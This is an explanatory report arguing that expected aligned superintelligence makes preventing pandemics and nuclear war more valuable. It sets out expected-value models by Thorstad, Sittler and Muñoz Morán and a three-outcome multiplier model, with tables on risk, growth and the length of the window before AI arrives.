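# Surviving until aligned superintelligence as a reason to prevent pandemics and nuclear war

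## What is the argument, and which view does it answer?

The survival argument is a line of reasoning about how to set priorities among threats to humanity when advanced artificial intelligence may be close. Some people who expect such AI no longer see much point in work on pandemics and nuclear war. AI will soon either solve those problems or end the human future, they think, and either way the work comes to nothing. People who make the survival argument start from the same expectation about AI and reach the opposite verdict:

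1. If developers build aligned superintelligence, the human future will probably be very large, good and secure.
2. There is a real chance that they will build it.
3. A pandemic or a nuclear war could come first, and could keep humanity from ever getting that far.
4. People can lower the chance of such a catastrophe by working on it now.
5. So that work protects a chance at a much larger future than anyone had in view while leaving AI out of account, and it is worth correspondingly more.

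None of this is a reason to build AI faster. The conclusion concerns the years before it arrives, however many there are.

### The terms

*Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than people. It is *aligned* if it reliably acts as its developers or humanity intend, and misaligned otherwise. The *transition* is the arrival of superintelligence, aligned or not.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as under a worldwide tyranny that never ends. Because the loss must be permanent, a plague that killed most people alive would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt, even though it would be the worst event in history.

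*Existential risk* is the probability of such a catastrophe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) defines total existential risk as the probability that accumulates over time, and examines which arrival date for superintelligence would minimize it. Splitting this total in two at the transition makes the survival argument easier to follow. Let *s* be the probability that humanity survives the non-AI dangers until the transition, and *q* the probability that the transition produces aligned AI if humanity reaches it. The probability of getting aligned AI is then *s* × *q*. Pandemics and nuclear war affect *s*, and the *pre-transition risk* is 1 − *s*.

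The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a planner who leaves out AI values the future at 1 unit, so an extra percentage point of survival is worth 0.01 units. She then includes the transition, with a future with aligned AI worth 100 units, *q* equal to one half, and, for simplicity, every other outcome worth nothing. The same percentage point is now worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 100 = 0.5 units, fifty times as much. Other inputs would give a different ratio, possibly below 1, but the planner has no reason to assume in advance that thinking about AI must lower it.

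### Where the idea comes from

The argument's central moral claim comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nobody disputes that each is worse than the one before. Parfit supposed that most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the 99% war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because survivors of the 99% war could rebuild, and civilisation might have most of its history still to come.

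If extinction is so much worse than near-extinction because it destroys humanity's future, then how bad it is depends on how much future would be lost. By Parfit's reasoning, someone who comes to believe that aligned AI would enlarge that future should worry more about anything that might prevent it. The argument is weaker for a war that humanity recovers from, because by this measure such a war is the smaller loss, however terrible for those who live through it.

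*Charting the precipice* (Bernard, 2023) credits Parfit and the astronomer Carl Sagan with the related idea of a *time of perils*, in which existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives a limited period. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential catastrophe and existential risk for the field, and Toby Ord adopted his definitions in *The Precipice* (2020). Ord dates the start of the dangerous period to the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and expects it to last a few centuries at most. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 10% from unaligned AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war.

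Safety after the perils matters as much as the size of the future. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, writes for longtermists, people who count influence on the distant future as a key moral priority. She observes that almost nothing anyone does today will predictably matter in trillions of years, but that preventing extinction looks like an exception. She adds that if humans died out a few decades later anyway, saving them would have no lasting effect. The first premise includes the word "secure" for this reason.

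Bernard comes close to stating the whole argument. He describes a view he finds common among people who worry about AI, which holds that risk is high, that aligned AI would bring it down and keep it down, and that the resulting future would be overwhelmingly valuable. He breaks this view into 18 premises. One is that other risks are not negligible but are not certain to wipe out humanity before aligned AI exists. A reader objected that the view would hold without the "not negligible" part, because AI risk alone makes the period before aligned AI dangerous, and Bernard agreed.

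That concession suits Bernard's purpose of examining the case for reducing existential risk in general and AI risk above all. Someone arguing for pandemic prevention can't make it, because if the non-AI risks are negligible there is next to nothing to prevent. Bernard thought the premises were unlikely to all be true, and that anyone who relied on this version alone would have to be comfortable acting on probabilities below 1%. But he was assessing the claim that reducing existential risk is *overwhelmingly* valuable. It takes less to show that the prospect of AI makes work on pandemics more valuable.

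### The view on the other side

The title of a forum post that readers were debating in May 2025 puts the opposing view bluntly: *AI can solve all EA problems, so why keep focusing on them?* EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to steer money and careers to where they do the most good. By that October, MacAskill (2025), in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, was describing the movement as at a crossroads, with some people regarding it as a legacy that AI safety would replace and others wanting to go back to "classic" causes such as global health.

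The most careful treatment of the view comes from critics, Hayley Clatterbuck and her colleagues at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that studies how to choose between causes. They had often heard the view from potential funders and from people in other fields who had begun to doubt their own projects. They found people making three different arguments.

Some people argue that there is little reason to hand out malaria treatments or campaign against factory farms if an aligned superintelligence will soon solve both problems. Clatterbuck and her colleagues answer that even if AI solves a problem in five years, progress made during those five years still matters. They also ask how AI would solve it. Hardware, energy, law and politics can all keep a solution from being used after it is invented, and intelligence alone may not remove these obstacles. They give the example of HIV, for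 which excellent drugs exist, yet one estimate is that recent American political decisions will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. They add that if AI will solve everything, it will presumably solve AI safety as well, yet few people who make this argument want to stop work on AI safety.

A simpler reply for pandemics and nuclear war is that an AI that could stop any plague fifteen years from now would not help with one that breaks out in ten.

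The argument answers the view that misaligned AI will soon kill everyone, so nothing else matters. The reply compares this to global nuclear war, which would also make most present work pointless, yet nobody concluded from that risk that all other work should stop. The value of other work depends on how probable the catastrophe is. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, the work is still worthwhile in the other 90% of cases, so its value falls by a tenth. It comes close to zero only if doom is nearly certain.

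One view is that AI will change the world so thoroughly that plans made today will be obsolete, so people should save money, keep their options open and start again afterwards. Clatterbuck and her colleagues reply that more information is always on the way in every field, and that a cause loses its experts if it suspends work. They add that if someone has no idea whether AI will help or hinder a project, the possibilities may cancel out and leave the present plan as the best one available. Waiting is also very poorly suited to preventing catastrophes, because the dangerous period is the wait itself, and resources saved for after the transition are useful only if people survive to use them.

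### The bottleneck

In Rethink Priorities' reconstruction, the three arguments share a structure. The value of the future depends on how the AI revolution goes, and other causes have no significant independent effect on that value. So the only effective thing to do is to make the AI revolution go well, and the only effective way to do that is to work directly on AI safety and alignment.

The authors dispute every step of the argument. They think people overestimate the bottleneck, because the change may be slow and uneven, with many events spread over years and countries. They cite Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that, barring something quite unforeseeable, the century would end with human life extinct, civilisation reduced to barbarism or the world under a single government. They also doubt that work on AI should take priority by default, since some of it may speed up the technology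 it is supposed to make safe. And they argue that other work also helps with the AI transition. Biosecurity funding, for instance, builds disease surveillance and habits of international cooperation that could be useful in an AI crisis.

Even if everything of value in the future depends on the transition, it doesn't follow that only work on the transition matters, because humanity has to survive until then. The chance of a good outcome is *s* × *q*, where *s* is the chance that humanity survives until the transition and *q* is the chance that the transition then goes well. Direct work on AI safety raises only *q*. The more the future depends on the transition, and the better the world after it would be, the more humanity loses by dying out first. Progress in alignment also makes survival more valuable, since every gain in *q* makes each point of *s* worth more. Clatterbuck and her colleagues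 come close to this argument when they mention that biosecurity is a hedge against non-AI existential threats, but they say little about it and move on to biosecurity's side benefits for AI.

The two replies to the opposing view are in some tension. If Clatterbuck and her colleagues are right that the transition will be diffuse and less decisive than people imagine, other work keeps its old value, but there is also less reason to think that survival has become many times more valuable. The survival argument is strongest against opponents who expect the most from AI. It is also narrower than the Rethink Priorities defence. Malaria and factory farming do not threaten to stop humanity from reaching the transition, so the survival argument adds no support for work on them.

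### Undercut or outweighed

AI could lead someone to give up work on pandemics in two ways, which the debate often conflates. AI *undercuts* the work if it lowers the work's value. AI work *outweighs* it if the work keeps its value but effort spent on AI would do more good. Suppose a project to stockpile protective equipment was worth 10 units before anyone thought about AI. If it is now worth 1, AI has undercut it. If it is still worth 10, or has risen to 30, and an AI safety project of the same cost is worth 100, AI work has outweighed it.

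*Longtermists should work on AI* is a clear example of the outweighing claim. It argues that no other cause has such large upsides and downsides, and that the returns to AI work are so high that a big gap between AI and other causes would remain even after diminishing returns set in. A commenter on the Rethink Priorities analysis thought this was the main reason people favour AI, so a rebuttal of undercutting was "basically irrelevant". Clatterbuck replied that she and her colleagues had wanted a specific, manageable question and had not addressed the overall ranking of causes.

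The survival argument is likewise an answer to undercutting. A project can become fifty times more valuable and still be less valuable than another, so whether preventing pandemics and nuclear war is better than AI safety work is a separate question.

A smaller problem can be the better one to work on. In *Ajeya's quick takes*, Ajeya Cotra put existential risk at about 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology, but still advised many generalists working on AI safety and policy to consider moving to biosecurity. She thought biosecurity was far more neglected and had more straightforward work to be done. She deferred to a colleague for the biological estimate, which already accounted for short AI timelines and people misusing AI to make pathogens, but not for a misaligned AI using pathogens in a takeover.

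The same commenter doubted that AI could make other work substantially *more* valuable. Without strong arguments to the contrary, the commenter would assume that an idea that looked great when people ignored AI will not generally look much better once they consider it. This is a reasonable default, because people chose their projects to suit a world without transformative AI, and a large change to the world makes more plans worse than better.

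Clatterbuck offered two counterexamples. If AI is going to make factory farming crueller and more efficient through a particular technology, a campaign to ban that technology looks much better than it did before. Controls on the ingredients of biological weapons are currently good bets but not great ones, because an attacker's main obstacle is knowledge. If AI removes that obstacle, the controls become far more valuable.

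In both of her examples, the work gains value because AI makes the problem worse. The survival argument doesn't depend on that. Even if the chance of a catastrophic pandemic stayed the same, preventing one would be worth more because more would be at stake. Clatterbuck allowed for this in her reply to another reader, who had suggested that AI might cut the expected value of other causes by 50–90%. She didn't want to replace one general rule with a milder one, partly because AI might "raise the stakes of decisions we make now". The sceptic's default also has less force here than elsewhere, because survival isn't a plan tailored to a world without AI, and almost any good future requires it.

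## Why is surviving a dangerous period worth more when a safe one follows?

Hutchinson noted that saving humanity from one catastrophe has little lasting effect if another follows a few decades later. The planner in the earlier example valued the future with aligned AI at 100 units without asking how long it would last. A value that high usually depends on an assumption about how much risk remains afterwards.

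Ord (2014), in *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, built a model that makes this assumption explicit. He found that in a simple and natural model the value of reducing existential risk was "large, but not overwhelming", although several people had argued that it was overwhelmingly important. He also worked out what else would have to be true for the value to become vast. Sittler (2018), whom other authors cite as Tom Adamczewski, developed the model further in *The expected value of the long-term future*.

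The philosopher David Thorstad then used the model to argue, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), that the higher people think existential risk is, the less they should value reducing it. The one good reply he allows is the time of perils hypothesis. The survival argument relies on that hypothesis, so his mathematics also shows what its supporters need to be true.

### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts by assuming that every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same probability, *r*, of an existential catastrophe, and that every such catastrophe causes human extinction, so nothing of value follows it.

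Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − *r*, through the first two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the world, V[W], is the value of each century multiplied by the chance of getting through it:

V[W] = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century the world is worth only 4*v*, the value of four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999*v*.

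Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without changing the risk in any later century. The chance of getting through this century rises by *fr*. If humanity does get through, it has the century itself, worth *v*, and then faces the same prospects as it does today, worth *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. Together these come to *v*/*r*. The value of the action, V[X], is therefore

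V[X] = fr × v/r = fv

The level of risk cancels out, so a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.1*v* whether *r* is high or low. If *r* is 20%, the cut adds two percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5*v*. If *r* is 2%, the cut adds only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth 50*v*. Even eliminating this century's risk would add only the equivalent of one century.

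This cap exists because humanity faces the same danger again after a rescue. If the risk is high, there is a lot to prevent, but humanity probably won't last long whatever anyone does now, while a low risk allows a long future but leaves little risk to remove. Sittler quotes Ord's remark that there is "no sweet spot between these extremes".

Thorstad argues that comparing risk reductions in percentage points weakens the pessimist's case further. A percentage point of survival is worth 0.01*v*/*r*, which is 5*v* if the risk is 0.2% per century and only 0.05*v* if it is 20%. This is his reply to the objection that the comparison should use percentage points because cutting a risk from 20% to 10% is much harder than cutting it from 2% to 1%.

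Percentage points are also the better measure for work on a single threat, because *r* includes every threat. A forum *Summary* of Thorstad's later criticisms applies this to pandemics. Many longtermists put total risk at 15–20% per century or higher, far more than they attribute to biology, so the people biosecurity saves still face the other dangers. Once we correct for this, and for work that protects only the current century, biosecurity may look less cost-effective than the best short-term charities. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that these charities can save a year of life for about $100.

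Longer-lasting protection raises the cap, but less than one might expect. Removing all risk for ten centuries is worth 10*v*. Permanently cutting the risk by 10%, from 20% per century to 18%, is worth only five-ninths of *v*. Permanently cutting it by 90%, to 2%, is worth 45*v*, because it raises the value of the world from 4*v* to 49*v*.

### What growth adds

Assuming that every century has the same value is unrealistic, because later centuries may have more people living longer and better lives. Someone who expects aligned AI will also expect a great deal of growth. Thorstad therefore considers two cases: linear growth, where the *N*th century is worth *N* times as much as the present one, and quadratic growth, where it is worth *N*² times as much.

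On any path, every term in V[W] includes the chance of surviving this century, 1 − *r*, so surviving it is worth V[W]/(1 − *r*). Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises that chance by *fr*, so the cut is worth *fr* × V[W]/(1 − *r*). This equals *fv*/*r* with linear growth and *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*² with quadratic growth.

If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by 10% is worth 0.5*v* with linear growth and 4.5*v* with quadratic growth, compared with 0.1*v* without growth. If the risk is 0.2%, the same cut is worth 50*v* with linear growth and 49,950*v* with quadratic growth. Growth therefore makes a much larger difference when the risk is low.

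Growth puts most of the value into late centuries, and humanity is very unlikely to reach them if the risk stays high. At a 20% risk per century, humanity has an 11% chance of getting through ten centuries and about a 1 in 70,000 chance of getting through fifty. With quadratic growth, the tenth century would be worth 100*v* but adds only about 11*v* to the expected value of the world. The fiftieth would be worth 2,500*v* but adds less than 0.04*v*. Expecting AI to make the distant future splendid is therefore not enough to show that survival now is worth much more, unless the benefits come early or the risk falls.

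### The model with a safe period

Thorstad turns the time of perils hypothesis into a model by changing one assumption. The risk is *r* in each of the next *N* centuries. If humanity gets through them all, the risk drops to a much lower level, r_l, and stays there. V_SAFE is the value of the world at the moment when the safe period begins, and by the same sum as before it equals *v*(1 − r_l)/r_l. The world today is then worth

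V[W] = [1 − (1 − r)^N] × v(1 − r)/r + (1 − r)^N × V_SAFE

The part before the plus sign is the expected value of the dangerous centuries themselves. The part after it is the chance of getting through all of them, multiplied by the value of the safe period. Applying the rule for a cut of *f* in this century's risk gives

V[X] = fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_SAFE

What the action gains within the dangerous period is always less than *fv*, so it can't be large. Nearly everything depends on r(1 − r)^(N−1) f V_SAFE, which Thorstad calls the crucial factor. It is a product of three quantities:

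- *fr* is the extra chance of getting through the present century.
- (1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) is the chance of then getting through the remaining dangerous centuries, which the action does nothing to make safer.
- V_SAFE is what humanity gains by reaching the end of them.

Take a risk of 20% per century for two centuries, then 0.1% per century for ever. The safe period is worth 999*v*. A 10% cut in this century's risk adds 0.02 to the chance of getting through it, and humanity has a 0.8 chance of getting through the second century, so the crucial factor is 0.02 × 0.8 × 999*v*, or just under 16*v*. The gain within the two dangerous centuries adds only 0.036*v*. The total is 16*v*, compared with 0.1*v* in the Simple Model. The same action has become 160 times as valuable, and the only thing that has changed is the level of risk more than two hundred years from now. (The text of *High risk, low reward*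 gives 160 centuries for this case, but the paper's table and formula both give 16.)

Raising the chance of surviving this century by one percentage point is worth about 8*v* if the safe period follows and 0.05*v* if it doesn't, which is the same ratio as before.

The length of the dangerous period also changes how pessimism affects the value of the work. In the crucial factor, *r* appears once as the danger that can be removed and *N* − 1 times as danger still to come. For a given *f*, the product is largest when *r* equals 1/*N*. With ten dangerous centuries, raising the risk beyond 10% per century lowers the value of the work, but with only one, a higher risk always raises it, because no dangerous centuries follow the one people are trying to make safer. Thorstad's objection to pessimists therefore no longer applies if the dangerous period is about to end.

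### How quickly the gain disappears

The factor of 160 depends on a short dangerous period and a very safe one after it. Thorstad calculates the value of the same 10% cut, again with a risk of 20% in each dangerous century, for a range of assumptions:

| Risk per century after the perils | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
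| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

If the dangerous period lasts two centuries, each tenfold increase in the later risk reduces the value of the cut by nine-tenths. Even a later risk of 1% per century limits the expected future to 99 centuries, and the cut is then worth 1.6*v*.

A longer dangerous period lowers the value by reducing the middle quantity in the crucial factor, the chance of surviving that period. At 20% risk per century, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving two centuries, an 11% chance of surviving ten, and about a 1% chance of surviving twenty. With fifty dangerous centuries, the safe period hardly matters, and the value falls back to the Simple Model's 0.1*v* in every row.

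Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend and a long, happy life probably follows, it makes sense to spend a lot on getting through the weekend. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die before it ends and would do better to make the remaining days as pleasant as possible.

Sittler worked through an intermediate case, in which the risk is 10% per century for a thousand years and 0.1% after that. Halving this century's risk adds 19.5 centuries to humanity's expected future, compared with half a century in the Simple Model. So the gain can be large even if safety is a thousand years away, provided the risk along the way is lower, but it falls short of the near-certainty of a vast future that people sometimes have in mind.

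Sittler also criticises a shortcut that Ord calls the trivial model, which multiplies the value of humanity reaching its full potential by one minus the total risk of never getting there. The planner's calculation has this form. Sittler warns that people who use it may treat the total risk as if it were this century's risk alone. With ten dangerous centuries ahead, removing a percentage point of risk from one of them adds much less than a percentage point to the chance of reaching safety. The shortcut is accurate only if the danger people are working on is the last serious one.

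Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall as far and as fast as the argument requires. But he explicitly leaves open the possibility that AI would reduce it, because that question is too large for his paper.

Nobody knows what the later risk would be, and this uncertainty raises the value of survival. Suppose that, after two dangerous centuries, the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% per century for ever. The 10% cut is worth 1.6*v* in the first case and 160*v* in the second, so its expected value is about 81*v*. Averaging the two risks first, and putting 0.505% into the formula, would give only 3.2*v*. A commenter on the forum post *the discount rate is not zero* makes the same point using a result by the climate economist Martin Weitzman. Over long periods the lowest plausible rate dominates the average, because futures with high rates soon contribute very little. The commenter concludes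 that one needs only a reasonable chance of lasting safety, not confidence in it. The mathematics is correct, but nearly all of the 81*v* comes from the optimistic case, so the result depends on how good the reasons are for taking that case seriously.

### Years instead of centuries

A model that counts in centuries is awkward for someone who expects the transition within a decade or two. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán rebuilds the model in years, partly because of near-term AI. Each year has its own risk and value. To find the value of the world, he multiplies each year's value by the chance of surviving through the end of that year, then adds up the results. He also adds *persistence*, the number of years an action keeps the risk down. A law that the next government repeals might have a persistence of five years, while a shield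 against asteroids might last for thousands.

He illustrates the method with a 20% risk over the next hundred years (0.2229% a year), followed by a risk of 0.01% a year until the world ends after 10,000 years. The expected future is about 5,117 years long. Halving the higher risk for five years raises the chance of surviving those years by a little over half a percentage point and lengthens the expected future by 28.6 years. If the annual risk stayed at 0.2229% for ever, the same reduction would add about 2.5 years.

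Muñoz Morán then combines four patterns of risk with five paths for value. Risk can stay constant, drop once after a time of perils, decay gradually, or rise twice in what he calls great filters, which are dangerous periods separated by calmer times. Value can stay constant or grow linearly, quadratically or cubically, and cubic growth is a common way to model the settlement of space. Value can also follow a logistic path, rising steeply and then levelling off at a ceiling. He mentions transformative AI as a possible cause of such a rise.

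The results below are for an action that removes one ten-thousandth of the annual risk for five years. The unit is the value of one year of the world as it was in 2023, with about 8 billion people alive.

| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
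| Two great filters | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual decay | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

A later safe period raises the value of the action more when value grows faster, because it gives humanity a good chance of reaching the late years, when growth has had time to build up. Assuming a time of perils instead of constant risk makes the action about 18 times as valuable if value stays constant, 330 times with linear growth, 7,300 times with quadratic growth and 160,000 times with cubic growth.

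The logistic path breaks this pattern, with a factor of only 48, probably because value rises early on this path and humanity enjoys much of it even if the risk never falls. The logistic path matters for the survival argument because people who expect AI to transform the economy expect something closer to it than to steady growth. On Muñoz Morán's figures, an early boom alone makes survival far more valuable than it would be if value stayed constant, and safety then multiplies the result again.

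A second great filter lowers the value of the action by only 18–19%, roughly what one would expect if it gives humanity another one-in-five chance of dying out. The survival argument therefore still holds if a serious danger follows the transition, but not if an endless series of them does. A gradual decline in risk hardly raises the value of the action under the chosen settings, probably because the risk stays high for too long.

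Muñoz Morán compares the difference between the smallest and largest results to the difference between walking 17 centimetres and walking from London to Sydney. In the time of perils row of his table, the action is about 6 million times as valuable under cubic growth as under constant value (his text gives 11 million, but the table doesn't support that). He warns readers against relying on any particular number, because there is so little data to fit the model to.

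The results depend heavily on how low the risk falls in the safe period. A reader commenting on the version that Rethink Priorities published pointed out that the risk never falls below 1 in 10,000 a year. At that rate, humanity has about a 1 in 10^43 chance of lasting another million years, which the reader thought amounted to assuming that a long-lived technological civilisation is impossible. Muñoz Morán replied that the same rate gives a 99% chance of surviving each century, and that he had no strong intuitions about how the risk would behave over millennia.

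The reader's objection helps explain why the factor for constant value is only 18. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year is about 1% per century, and in Thorstad's table a 1% risk per century after two dangerous centuries gives a factor of 16. So the two models agree fairly closely, and a lower risk in the safe period would raise Muñoz Morán's figures just as it raises Thorstad's.

Another comment describes how the estimated risk can fall even if nothing happens to make humanity safer. Suppose that humanity faces the same risk of extinction in every century, but that nobody knows what it is, and every value between 0 and 100% is equally likely. The chance of extinction in the first century is one half. Civilisations with a high risk mostly die early, so for those that survive the first century the chance in the second is one third, and in the *n*th century it is 1/(*n* + 1). The chance of lasting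 a million years is then about 1 in 10,000. The starting assumption is crude, as the comment concedes, but the example shows that it is a strong claim to say the later risk is known and will never change.

### What a short window changes

How long a reduction in risk lasts matters less if the danger is about to end. In the time of perils with constant value, an action whose effect lasts fifty years is worth ten times as much as one whose effect lasts five. Extending the effect from fifty years to five hundred only a little more than doubles its value, because most of the danger has passed by then. Muñoz Morán doubts that large reductions in risk often last for more than fifty years, since politics and technology change and someone else might have done the same thing later anyway. That is a serious limitation if the perils last for a thousand years, but a minor one if the transition to safety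 comes in twenty, because protection has to last only until then.

The total risk also depends on how long the dangerous period lasts. In a model that counts time in centuries, that period can't be shorter than one century, which carries a 20% risk. At the same annual rate, the risk is 2.2% over ten years, 4.4% over twenty and 10.6% over fifty. A planner who expects the transition in ten years but uses the 20% figure would overstate the risk that could be prevented by a factor of nine.

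Counting in centuries also hides whether the work will be ready in time. If the transition comes in ten years, a vaccine factory that takes fifteen years to build would be too late to protect anyone before it. A model that counts only in centuries would still value the factory the same as a stockpile of masks that is ready next year.

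## When does reducing other risks gain value from aligned AI, and when does it lose value?

Aligned AI makes surviving today more valuable by making the future safer, but it adds little if humanity would soon have become safe without it. The prospect of AI also lowers the value of preventing pandemics and nuclear war, because the AI may be misaligned and because it may arrive so soon that there is little time for either catastrophe to happen first. The model below combines these effects. It is original to this report, although its parts resemble earlier work by Ord, Sittler and Thorstad.

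### Three outcomes

Suppose that the future can go in only three ways:

- A pandemic or a nuclear war stops humanity before the transition. This has probability 1 − *s*, and the future is then worth V_E.
- Humanity reaches the transition and the AI is aligned. This has probability *s* × *q*, and the future is worth V_A.
- Humanity reaches the transition and the AI is misaligned. This has probability *s* × (1 − *q*), and the future is worth V_M.

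The expected value of the future is then

s[qV_A + (1 − q)V_M] + (1 − s)V_E

Raising *s* by one percentage point takes a hundredth of the probability away from early extinction and divides it between aligned and misaligned AI. It is worth

0.01 × [qV_A + (1 − q)V_M − V_E]

Someone who leaves AI out expects a future worth V_0 if humanity gets past the same date. For that person the point is worth 0.01 × (V_0 − V_E). Dividing one by the other gives the multiplier:

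multiplier = [qV_A + (1 − q)V_M − V_E] / (V_0 − V_E)

Taking AI into account makes reducing other risks more valuable if the multiplier is above 1 and less valuable if it is below 1.

In the simplest case, misaligned AI and extinction both leave nothing of value, so V_M and V_E are zero. The multiplier is then qV_A/V_0, which exceeds 1 only if V_A/V_0 exceeds 1/*q*. If *q* is 50%, the future with aligned AI has to be more than twice as valuable as the future people expected before. If *q* is 10%, it has to be more than ten times as valuable, and if *q* is 1%, more than a hundred times. In the earlier example, V_A/V_0 was 100 and *q* was 50%, so the multiplier was 50.

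Clatterbuck and her colleagues described a special case of this when they said that a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe reduces the value of other work by only a tenth. They held the value of the future fixed, so V_A/V_0 was 1 and only *q* affected the result. The survival argument works only if the ratio is large enough to make up for *q*.

People disagree widely about how low *q* might be. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, describes a December 2024 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. On average, the researchers put the chance that AI will cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 18%, with a median of 10%. About a quarter of them put it at 25% or more. If misalignment were 10% to 25% likely, the future with aligned AI would need to be only 1.1 to 1.3 times as valuable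 as the baseline. Those ratios are probably too low, because the survey question also covered futures in which superintelligence never arrives, and only a tenth of the invited researchers replied. If misalignment were 95% likely, the future with aligned AI would need to be 20 times as valuable as the baseline.

Whether or not V_M and V_E are zero, the multiplier exceeds 1 when qV_A + (1 − q)V_M is greater than V_0, provided that survival was worth something in the baseline. V_E, the value that might remain or arise after human extinction, does not appear in this inequality, so it affects how much AI raises the value of survival but not whether it does.

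The effect of V_E on the multiplier can also mislead. Take *q* = 0.5, V_A = 10, V_0 = 1 and V_M = 0. If V_E is zero, the multiplier is 5. If V_E is 0.5, the multiplier rises to 9, but a percentage point of survival probability is worth 0.045 units instead of 0.05. The multiplier rises only because the baseline value of survival, V_0 − V_E, falls by half.

V_M, the value of a world with misaligned AI, can reduce the value of survival further. If a misaligned AI would create a world as bad as the aligned one is good, and the two are equally likely, they cancel and surviving until the transition is worth nothing. If the misaligned world would be even worse, survival has negative value. But people might live tolerably under an AI with odd goals, and then V_M adds to the case for surviving.

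The model simplifies by using a single *q*, but the value of preventing a catastrophe depends on *q* in the worlds that the work saves. Governments that only just avoid a war may be left hostile to each other and inclined to race to build AI. If *q* is 0.5 in general but 0.3 in those worlds, the factor in the earlier example is thirty, not fifty.

### The baseline problem

The multiplier depends on V_0 as much as on V_A, but V_0 is awkward to estimate because it describes a future that people who expect AI no longer think will happen.

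Thorstad's model offers a way to quantify this. Suppose every century is worth *v*, and aligned AI immediately lowers existential risk to 0.1% per century and keeps it there. V_A is then 999*v*. Let *q* be one half. The table varies only what would have happened without AI.

| Risk without AI, from the same date | V_0 | V_A/V_0 | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% per century for ever | 4v | 250 | 125 |
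| 20% for 20 centuries, then 0.1% | 15v | 65 | 32 |
| 20% for 10 centuries, then 0.1% | 111v | 9 | 4.5 |
| 20% for 2 centuries, then 0.1% | 641v | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3% for ever | 32v | 31 | 15 |
| 3% for 2 centuries, then 0.1% | 942v | 1.1 | 0.5 |

Surviving until AI arrives becomes far more valuable if the danger would otherwise never end, because AI is then the only way to end it. If humanity would be safe in two centuries anyway, AI brings that safety forward a little and adds a 50% chance of losing everything. At a 20% risk per century, the benefit of earlier safety and the added risk balance when about three more dangerous centuries lie ahead. Ord expects the dangerous period to last a few centuries at most, so on his view the security AI could bring adds little or nothing by itself to the value of reducing other risks.

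The rows with a 20% risk need care because estimates of 15–20% per century usually include the danger from AI, which V_0 must exclude. Ord's figures for engineered pandemics and nuclear war add up to about 3% over the next hundred years. People who think AI makes up most of the total risk must also think that a world without AI would be fairly safe, and the safer they think it would be, the less value aligned AI can add.

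Aligned AI might make each century better as well as safer. If it made every century ten times as valuable, every multiplier in the table would be ten times as large, unless the same improvement would have come without AI.

It is odd that this result depends so much on what people used to think. Suppose Ana and Ben both now believe that V_A is 100 and *q* is one half. Ana had thought that humanity would probably die out within a few centuries, so her V_0 was 1. Ben had always expected humanity to settle the galaxy safely, so his was 100. By their own estimates, AI has made an extra percentage point of survival probability fifty times as valuable for Ana and half as valuable for Ben. Yet both now value that point at 0.5 units, so they should fund the same projects.

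The multiplier is therefore useful to people who supported work on pandemics before they thought about AI and now want to stop, because it shows whether their change of mind about AI is a reason to do so. A person deciding what to fund can ignore V_0 and look at qV_A. Ben's case can still be strong with a multiplier below 1, because he has always thought survival was enormously important, and half of that value is still large.

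### The window

The reasoning so far concerns the value of a point of survival, but a short window also leaves fewer points to gain. If nuclear conflict has a probability of 0.5% each year, the total risk is 22% over fifty years and 5% over ten, so a transition in ten years instead of fifty removes more than three quarters of the risk that anyone could have prevented. (The 0.5% is only an illustration, and it covers nuclear conflict in general, most of which humanity might survive.)

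Suppose that a programme lowers the annual risk by a small amount, *d*, and would go on doing so for *L* years. Without AI, it raises the chance of survival by about *dL*. If the transition comes after a shorter time, *T*, the programme raises the chance of reaching it by only about *dT*. The programme as a whole changes in value by

net factor ≈ (T/L) × qV_A/V_0

again with V_M and V_E at zero. With *T* = 10, *L* = 50 and *q* = 0.5, the net factor is a tenth of V_A/V_0. The programme breaks even when the future with aligned AI is ten times as valuable as the baseline. Without the window, a ratio of two would have been enough.

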